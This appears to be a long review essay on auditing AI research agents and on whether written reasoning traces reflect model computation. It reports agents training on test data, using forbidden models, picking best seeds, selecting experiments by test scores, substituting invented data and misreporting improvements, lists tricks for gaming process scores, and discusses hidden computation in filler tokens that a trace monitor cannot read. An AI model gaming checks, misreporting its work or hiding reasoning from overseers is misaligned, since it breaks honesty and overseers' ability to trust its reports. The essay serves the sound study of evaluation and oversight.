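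The rule-breaking score can be checked against the rulings of the language-model tasks' organisers, who had already decided whether agents trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. Shi and colleagues' method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the organisers considered cheating, and missed one whose crucial script was missing from the record. It flagged 23 of the 91 runs in total. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but the method also looks for offences that the organisers' rulings didn't cover, such as repeating an experiment with different random seeds and keeping the best result.

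### Improvements that were not real

The benchmark had logged the true result of each experiment for some of the chip-design and training-speed runs, so Shi and colleagues could compare the agent's conclusions with those results. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run.

| The agent read the result as | Real improvement, training speed | Real improvement, chip design |
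|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

On the training-speed task, results that the agents called improvements were much more likely to be real improvements than other results were. But most of the claimed improvements were noise. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. On the chip design task, a result that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than a result it didn't comment on.

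The definition may be a little harsh, because an agent could reasonably call a result an improvement if it beat the version just before it. Even so, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments on the training-speed task built on an improvement that wasn't real. A final score wouldn't reveal this, since one real improvement among many false ones is enough to raise it.

### Padding the record and leaving things out

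An agent that knew how its record would be scored could write text to raise its score. Shi and colleagues list five ways to do this and a defence against each.

| Trick | Defence |
|---|---|
| State many trivial hypotheses | A hypothesis earns nothing without an executed action that tests it |
| Present tool output as a new insight | Code checks when the information first appeared in the record |
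| Cite earlier thoughts as evidence | Support must come from an executed action |
| Admit mistakes without fixing them | The agent must change the work itself |
| Make no predictions that could fail | Every experiment counts towards the total, whether or not the agent stated an expectation |

The fourth defence looks weaker in practice than in the list. Shi and colleagues also count a contradicted idea as dealt with if the agent states a cause for the failure, so an agent could get credit by inventing a plausible cause without repairing anything. The agents in the study didn't know about the scoring, and the researchers say the natural next step is to test the defences against an agent trained or prompted to beat them.

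Leaving reasoning out of the record causes the opposite problem. Claude Opus 5 had the best average evidence score of six models, 0.78, and by far the worst experiment score, 0.08. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 on evidence and 0.51 on experiments. The contrast comes from how the scores treat missing text. Every check and experiment counts in the totals, but a check earns credit only if it bears on a written claim, and an experiment only if the agent wrote a verdict on it. An agent that runs good experiments but doesn't record its reasoning about them will therefore get a low experiment score. The evidence score takes its opportunities from the written claims, so an agent that writes little just has fewer opportunities to be scored on.

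Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish unwritten reasoning from reasoning that never happened. A score of 0.08 is therefore not evidence that Claude Opus 5 experiments badly. Developers who compared models by this score would partly be comparing how much of its reasoning each model writes down.

### Whether good habits go with good results

Shi and colleagues looked for features that distinguish successful runs from unsuccessful ones. They used only the agents' actions, which avoids the problem of missing text. The length of a run was unrelated to its rank. The best predictor was the number of ideas that the agent first tested in the second half of the run, with a rank correlation of 0.53. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more such ideas than the worst.

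Late exploration might help because returns on an old idea diminish. On chip design, fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced 10% of the real gains. However, Shi and colleagues chose late exploration as a predictor after comparing several, which makes a strong correlation easier to find by chance. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better run had more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten. Success may also lead to late exploration, since an agent whose run is going well may be freer to try new things.

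These studies don't report that agents with higher evidence, experiment or revision scores got better results. The scores may measure good scientific practice, but it is still unclear whether they predict success.

#### Logged errors

The number of logged errors, a cruder measure of process quality, was a poor guide to success rates in a smaller dataset, *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026). Three commercial models each attempted 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature, and their success rates ranged from 84% to 89%. But Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 logged errors per task, about 30 times as many as GPT-5.4's 0.08.

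Bansal and Balaji take this as evidence that grading only outputs hides important differences, but it could equally mean that the logged errors didn't matter much. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were failed tool calls, and an agent that gets an error message can fix its code and run it again. The researchers found reasoning errors partly by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", a method that penalises an agent for noticing its mistakes and misses any it overlooks.

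They also tried to predict success from eight features of each run, including the numbers of steps, tool calls, errors and revisions. None of the five methods they tried beat chance. The best ranked a successful run above a failed one only about half the time. The features describe the amount of activity rather than its quality, so a useful process measure could still exist. The success labels are also uncertain. A model judged whether runs succeeded and marked 87% as successful, but the baseline in the prediction test implies that only about 69% fell into the larger class. Half the runs had at most two steps, so there was often little process to measure.

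#### Search agents and their evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies small agents that answer factual questions by searching, and finds that they are right more often when they have better evidence. Experts annotated 190 traces to develop a marking scheme, and a model then graded 28,493 traces. Agents trained with reinforcement learning answered correctly 31.6% of the time when they had found clear and sufficient evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence.

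That training improved the agents' decisions about when to answer, but it made their reasoning less well grounded. Untrained agents answered without ever finding good evidence in 63.1% of traces, compared with 35.3% for trained agents. An untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt had the best grounding score, but the evidence it had found supported only about 27% of its reasoning steps.

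The grounding scores are low partly because of how the steps were marked. Every agent scored below 0.2 on steps that plan the next search, but a plan is not a factual claim and often comes before the agent has gathered any evidence. A third measure, of how well agents recover from poor searches, counts a correct final answer as a recovery, so it is unsurprising that the agent with the most accurate answers also scored highest on it.

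Shao, Lin and colleagues also gave agents evidence that other agents had collected. The original untrained model, which was the least accurate agent on its own, gained the most when it wrote answers from that evidence. Its main weakness may therefore have been finding evidence, which evaluators could not have learned from its answer score alone.

#### From a habit to a cause

Researchers can establish how common a habit is by reading records, but they can't establish from these correlations that the habit causes failure. Difficult problems could lead agents both to ignore evidence and to give wrong answers. Failure could also cause the habit, because an agent that is stuck keeps running tests and so collects more results that it doesn't use. To find out, researchers would have to change the habit, for example by making agents state what each result implies for their hypothesis, and then see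 whether the agents succeed more often.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines whether two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to report by looking at the test results. Test data should be kept for a single final evaluation, and using it to choose what to report inflates the reported performance.

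Researchers took sets of five experiments with a clear order from best to worst and recorded which one each system selected. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged.

| | Best experiment chosen | Worst experiment chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
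| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation scores. Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the change in the selections. A reader of the finished paper would see one experiment with a good test score and could not tell how the system had picked it.

### Auditing the paper with and without the log

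Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found other practices that the finished papers concealed. In one test they gave the systems a dataset in which 20% of the test labels were deliberately wrong, so a method that had learned the true rule would score about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller or invented set and didn't always disclose this in its papers.

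The researchers then measured how much an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gains from seeing the log and the code. They tested it on four faults, which were choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
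|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.4% | 74% |

The auditor was guessing when it had only the paper. The largest improvement was for leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. That comparison is a little artificial because the researchers created the leaks by editing the code and logs. If they left the text of the papers unchanged, an auditor with only the paper had nothing to find. Real leaks can be just as invisible in a paper, but planted ones may be easier to spot in the code than those that agents produce.

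False alarms remain a serious problem even with the full record. If 10 of every 100 projects had a given fault, the auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites higher accuracy for what appears to be a later version of the study, 81.5% with the working files and 53.7% with only the manuscript.

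Some of an auditor's apparent false alarms may point to real faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor sometimes flagged scientific code that had passed all of its tests. The researchers read 20 of these flags and found that some identified real differences between the code and its instructions, while others came from contradictory instructions or weak tests. Because a test suite measures outcomes, treating its results as the truth can make a good auditor look worse than it is.

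*FARS* (2026) describes 282 reviews in which people checked the claims in papers by an automated research system against the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common category of integrity problem was flawed experimental design, at 22.7%, which a good reader might notice in the text. The most serious problems included some that reviewers could find only by checking the files, such as numbers they couldn't trace to any output and descriptions that didn't match the code.

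#### How the record is organised

Auditors also do better when they can find the information they need. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), Queen, Ciucă and colleagues took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems and altered half of the claims to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6 then tried to identify the altered claims. They scored it using F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of altered claims it found.

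The auditor scored 0.965 when it had the record of DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, and 0.268 when it had only that system's report. The second score is below the 0.67 that the auditor would have scored by flagging all 50 claims, mainly because it flagged few claims when it had nothing to check them against.

Scores were lower for the other two systems, although their records also contained the evidence. One altered claim gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the true value. In another system's record, all three audits missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to select a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across several experiments.

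This test is narrower than a review of the research. An altered claim disagrees with the record, so the auditor can catch it by looking up the right number. A flawed experiment that the agent reports accurately would pass. Queen and colleagues say that the results don't measure scientific correctness, and they were testing a system they had built.

The study also compared two groups of four people, who each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. People with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors, while people who also had the full record and an AI auditor found 3.5. The difference is large even for such small groups, but it combines the effects of the record and the AI auditor. A third group with the auditor but no record would have separated them.

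One of these sessions uncovered a fault that nobody had planted. The auditor traced some stored predictions to a file of test data that the agent had downloaded against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before that round, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

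## Experiments on whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An execution record shows the commands an agent ran, but the reasoning the agent wrote beside them may have had no effect on what it did. People who grade a trace to learn about the model assume that the written reasoning either reflects or drives the computation that produced the answer. Researchers test this assumption by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes too.

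### Ways to intervene on a trace

Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 + 5 by writing "17 × 6 = 102" and then "102 + 5 = 107". Researchers can cut the trace after the first line and make the model answer at once, change 102 to 112 and check whether the answer becomes 117, or replace both lines with dots. Lanham, Chen and colleagues used early versions of all three tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Another method, resampling, leaves the text unchanged. Like automatic step labelling, it uses sampled completions. Researchers compare how often the model reaches the same answer when it continues from just before a step and from just after it.

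The tests measure different things. If the answer stays at 107 after the change to 112, the model may have ignored the line, or it may have spotted the mistake and multiplied again. Resampling misses the effect of steps that a model always gets right. A model that never fails at 17 × 6 reaches 107 equally often whether resampling starts before or after the first line, so the line seems to have no effect even if the model depends on it every time.

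### What answer rewards do to traces

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how traces change during reinforcement learning with answer rewards. Their measure of causal importance cuts the trace after each token and asks for the answer:

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer when the trace stops after k tokens, and p_T is its probability with the full trace. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the answer has probability 0 throughout the first half of the trace and 1 from then on, CIR is half its maximum. CIR is zero if the model would give the same answer before writing anything and no part of the trace changes that answer's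 probability.

The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outside reader can follow the trace to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. They call this a permissive test because a trace can pass with steps missing.

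Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with rewards for correct answers on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short algorithms. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, so the rewards had no consistent effect on either. Some reasoning traces became almost empty. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the model wrote only that the player needs to find the correct numbers for each cell. Llama 3.2-3B ended up copying the words "reasoning process here" from its prompt.

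The model apparently didn't need these traces. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly, without writing a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about five percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, writing a trace first was 18 points more accurate.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

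Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid, as a trace printed to illustrate the MATH results shows. The problem asks for the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square of area 4.5 with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. The triangle's area is ½ × 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5.

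#### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues raised both measures by training the model to imitate a few good traces before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both measures had fallen to nearly zero, they collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained the small model to imitate the steps, leaving out the final answers.

| Traces imitated first | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
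|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the imitation stage and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces.

The other repair adds the causal importance or the sufficiency score to the answer reward, and needs no expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could easily achieve sufficiency by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement.

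The quality of the new reasoning is less certain. In one printed example, a model rewarded for causal importance had to find the fewest swaps that would make a binary string alternate. It filled two lists with numbers that have no visible connection to the string and answered 557.

### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Much larger models also write many steps with little measurable effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them and asking for an answer immediately afterwards. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed. The second test can detect a step that is enough on its own to lead the model to the answer, even if the other steps make it unnecessary.

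A step's score is the average size of the two changes in the probability of the model's original answer. If altering the step lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.86 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported these results as showing that 30% to 60% of thinking steps had minimal causal effect.

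The percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is useless. The model has to answer right after the altered step. If that step sets up a long calculation, the model can't give the final answer yet, whether the step is right or wrong, so an early step can score almost zero even when the calculation depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average.

Deleting steps gives more direct evidence. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This doesn't prove that the low-scoring steps contributed nothing when the model first wrote them, since the remaining steps may contain results that depended on them.

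Zhao and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its own shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and the average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of one-third, not the 66% given in the paper.

### Computation behind a row of dots

A model can also benefit from the length of a trace without using its words. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a commercial model did no better with dots in place of its reasoning than when it answered immediately. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to benefit from dots. They trained a tiny model to decide whether any three multi-digit items in a list sum to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 3, 9 and 8 count as summing to zero because their total is 20. In one version of the task, the model solved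 every problem with dots before the answer but did poorly without them.

The model learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions didn't work. In theory, dots give a model more room for parallel work, but they don't let it write down a result and build on it. They therefore can't replace written reasoning on problems that need a long series of dependent steps, such as tracking an object through many swaps.

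Recent large models benefit from filler without special training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer with no written reasoning, it solved 51% of a set of fairly easy competition problems with filler and 45% without. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in the open model DeepSeek V3. Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61% on problems such as finding 3da − 79 given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where ab and da are each a single variable.

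Brauer and colleagues recovered the hidden intermediate values, such as da = 81, from the model's activations at the filler positions. Across four kinds of task and two models, their method succeeded 82% to 94% of the time. When they replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from a different problem, 35% of the answers changed, so the model was using what it had computed there. Someone with access to the activations could therefore check at least these simple calculations, even though the text showed only dots.

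### When a trace is informative

Traces seem to be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how early they could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used a probe on the activations, forced the models to answer early, and had another model read the partial trace and report whether the reasoning model had settled on an answer.

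On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder test.

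*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The text after that step gives little evidence of how the model found the answer. An early internal answer isn't necessarily a fault, though, since a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still write out a check.

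Resampling shows a similar pattern. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models continue the reasoning 50 times from each step, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Nearly every response to the hard AIME competition problems had at least one consequential step. Such steps were less common in responses to easier problems.

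Du and colleagues also argue that longer thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. With thinking enabled, the share of a small model's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. The later reasoning may still have been necessary, because every continuation included it. A model that reliably solves a problem by writing out 200 steps would also score high from the first step.

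#### Hints and hard questions

Another test inserts a hint, such as a claim that an expert favours answer B, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint when the model follows it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. Anthropic, by contrast, found that traces were less faithful on harder questions. Both results can be true because a simple hint gives the model an answer without any work, so a hard question with a simple hint may require less written reasoning than an easy question without one.

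Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, not as a full account of the reasoning. A scratchpad can omit a great deal and still contain the steps a difficult task requires.

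Even on hard problems, the written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes took clearly illogical shortcuts on problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition. The influence of the written reasoning also depends on the kind of decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when four models had to choose between refusing and obeying a request, most parts of their traces had no effect on the choice.

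### The dispute over reading traces as reasoning

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people shouldn't read traces as reasoning. The paper accepts that writing tokens before an answer improves accuracy, but notes that training usually rewards only the answer and that models can do well even after training on traces swapped between problems. Phrases such as "aha" may just imitate human writing. In the group's user study, people who saw a trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. The paper therefore advises users to verify the solution and ignore the trace.

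Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that these results were wrong and came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. His reply answers the claim that models can't solve such puzzles, but not the claim that their traces fail to show how they solve them. Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps in models from 2026.

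Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the published reasoning behind one of its mathematical proofs. Quanta notes that the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Outsiders can't run deletion or resampling tests on a summary, so the dispute is hard to settle for the strongest closed models.

In open models, Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and "aha" moments almost exclusively in responses where a probe showed large changes in the model's internal answer, so these phrases aren't always empty imitation. But the changes didn't consistently happen at the same point as the phrases, so any single "aha" is poor evidence that the model discovered something.

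### Judging a document and predicting a model

A grader can assess a proof without knowing whether the written reasoning produced the answer. If every inference is valid, the theorem is true whether the model used the text, ignored it or guessed. A reader can likewise check a research report against the data and the execution record. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly exempt tool calls from their criticism because a command has effects outside the model.

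Predicting what the model will do next is harder, because the important steps may not look important. In one geometry trace that Du and colleagues studied, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

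Du and colleagues trained models to find consequential steps from the text alone. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum that measurement noise allowed. In responses with right answers, the figure was 8% to 16%, although a perfect ranking could have reached about 72%. Even if a process grader can tell whether a step is correct, it can't reliably tell whether the model needed it.

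A model may write a correct self-check at the end of a solution without relying on it for the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the numbers earlier in a trace while leaving a correct check in place. In some cases the model recovered the right answer from the check, and in others it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. A grader judging only the mathematics would give the check full marks in either case, but only the cases where the model used it are evidence that the model will use a check to correct an error.

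## Which scores predict behaviour on unfamiliar problems

People often treat sound reasoning on familiar problems as a sign that a model will do well on unfamiliar ones. To test this, researchers can grade several models on the same familiar problems, scoring the answers and the reasoning separately. They then give the models problems that differ from the first set in a known way, and check which score better predicted the new results.

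### What a fair test needs

The models should include some with similar answer scores but different process scores. If the two scores always rise together, results after the shift can't show which one predicts behaviour better. A second score would also help most when models tie on the first, because models that tie on familiar problems can behave differently on new ones, as the work on underspecification found.

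The process grader should not see the answer key, or its score will partly reflect whether the answer was right. Researchers should choose their scores before looking at the new results, since one of many candidate measures will probably correlate well by chance. They also need a fair number of models, and should compare the process score with the best available answer test, not just with average accuracy. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle harder problems can start with its answers to the hardest questions in the existing test, which requires no extra testing.

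Published studies usually meet only some of these conditions. A 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues came fairly close to meeting them all, but it tested only six systems. In that study, systems with very different trace error on grade-school problems did about equally well on pre-algebra.

A high correlation between process scores and accuracy on the same problems doesn't show that the scores predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) uses a small classifier to label the role of each sentence in a model's reasoning, such as claim, evidence or doubt. Its score is higher when the sentences form recognisable arguments in a sensible order. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the score has a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy, but both were measured on the same problems.

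Differences between benchmarks may also account for much of the correlation. On the easy GSM8K, the seven models got 95% to 99% of answers right and had process scores of 0.59 to 0.75. On the much harder SuperGPQA, they got 38% to 62% right and had process scores of 0.47 to 0.58. That pattern would produce a correlation even if process scores didn't distinguish one model from another. On AIME problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical process scores, 0.582 and 0.581, but got 32% and 92% of the answers right.

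### Problems whose every step a program can check

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models, the size of GPT-2, on iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school word problems. Because a program generates each problem, the quantities that every step should use are known exactly. The training problems need at most 15 operations, and the test problems need up to 23.

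In one short problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Every result in the arithmetic is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
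|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem never mentions organs per manatee, so the model has to work out that it needs this total.

The checking program accepts a trace if each step uses only quantities already defined, takes the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right, and if the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. All the traces used to train the main model were valid and contained no unnecessary steps. These are its results on 4,096 problems at each level:

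| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with a valid trace | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (familiar) | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Neither score on familiar problems predicted the decline. At 15 operations the model scored nearly perfectly on both answers and process, but at 23 operations it got two-fifths of the answers wrong.

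The earlier formula for hidden invalid reasoning assumes that g, the chance of an invalid trace reaching the right answer, stays constant as problems get harder. This is the formula's weakest assumption, and the table supports it. From 20 to 23 operations, g stays between 32% and 34%, while the share of valid traces falls from 80% to 42%. (A few valid traces end in a wrong answer, because the program doesn't check whether a step should add or multiply.) The fall in valid traces, rather than a rise in g, made right answers weaker evidence of valid reasoning.

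#### How bad the invalid traces are

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Slightly more than half of these traces passed every syntax and arithmetic check, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the error.

| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse the trace | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity but got the right value | 234 |
| A step got a wrong value that did no harm | 143 |
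| Other | 21 |

Some of these faults are minor. In the manatee problem, a model might add the number of manatees per marsh to the ilea instead of the number of salivary glands. Both numbers are 21 and the problem states that they are equal, so many teachers would accept this, but the program would reject it.

The 143 traces with a wrong value are a clearer sign of bad reasoning. In 119 of them, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero, which erased the mistake. These 143 traces make up 6% of the right answers at 23 operations, so the 31.6% figure depends on a strict definition of validity.

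The exact accuracies also vary between training runs. A second model trained in the same way got 47.3% right at 23 operations, about ten points less than the first. But in each run, 68% of the right answers had valid traces, and this rose to 71% after twice as much training. The earlier study that introduced iGSM reported that 76.8% of answers at this level were right and had valid traces. Puduppully and colleagues found only 39.7% and could not reproduce the earlier result.

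### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged traces, which gave them models with various answer scores but no valid traces. For one model, they replaced each problem's trace with one from an unrelated problem. For others, they kept the right trace but jumbled the words and numbers in its opening sentences. At the 30% setting, the first two of the five steps in the manatee solution become an unreadable block, while the last three stay intact. They trained another model to answer with no trace.

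| Traces used in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
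| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

A model that always answered 0 would get about 15% right, so the swapped model was doing little better than that on unfamiliar problems.

The swapped model's results support using process checks. It got 82% of familiar problems right while writing about quantities from other problems. Anyone who read a few traces would have seen that they couldn't explain the answers, and would have been right to expect trouble. The model with no trace did slightly better on familiar problems, so the irrelevant traces apparently didn't help.

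The lightly shuffled model shows how a process check can mislead. Like the swapped model, it produced no traces that passed, yet it did as well on the harder problems as the model trained on valid traces. A developer who rejected models with invalid traces would have rejected one of the two best models in the table.

The all-or-nothing check is part of the problem, because it fails a whole trace for one unreadable sentence. A grader that marked steps separately might have given the lightly shuffled model some credit for its intact later steps and the swapped model none. It would still need a rule for readable steps that rely on a number from the shuffled text.

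#### The best predictor in this experiment

Answer accuracy at 15 operations, the hardest familiar level, predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar 20-operation problems better than the validity check did. It ranked the eight models in the same order, except that the top two, which were less than a point apart, swapped places. The validity check only separated the model trained on valid traces from the others.

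Average accuracy on familiar problems was less helpful because most of those problems are short. The 30% shuffled model averaged 98.6%, only 1.4 points below the best model, but solved barely half as many problems with 20 operations. Its weakness was already visible at 15 operations, where its accuracy was 74.9%. The swapped model's answers also showed a weakness on longer problems, as it solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only a fifth of those with 15.

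This is an easy case for answer scores. The unfamiliar problems are longer versions of the familiar ones, so the hardest familiar problems closely resemble them. When the subject or format changes instead, there may be no familiar problems that closely resemble the new ones. The researchers also created the differences between the models by damaging the training data, and ordinary models may differ in other ways.

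Whether the swapped model fails also depends on the kind of shift. Puduppully and colleagues discuss earlier maze experiments in which models trained on swapped traces did well on new types of maze and sometimes did best of all. This is possibly because the new mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, while the harder word problems require more steps that depend on earlier ones. An irrelevant trace can't hold the intermediate results those steps need.

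#### Tiny models that learn with and without steps

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, also found that the benefit of written steps depends on the shift. Their models have about a million parameters. In one task, the model reads a string of nested brackets and writes the path to the most deeply nested pair. In the other, it finds the largest group of adjacent innermost brackets. Some models learned only the answers, while others learned to remove brackets step by step until the answer remained.

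Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on familiar types of string, so their answer scores tied. The models that wrote steps did better in 10 of 12 comparisons on depths or group sizes left out of training. When the missing depths were in the middle of the range, they got 98.0% right on the first task, compared with 80.5% for models that wrote only the answer. With dots in place of the steps, accuracy was 4.3%.

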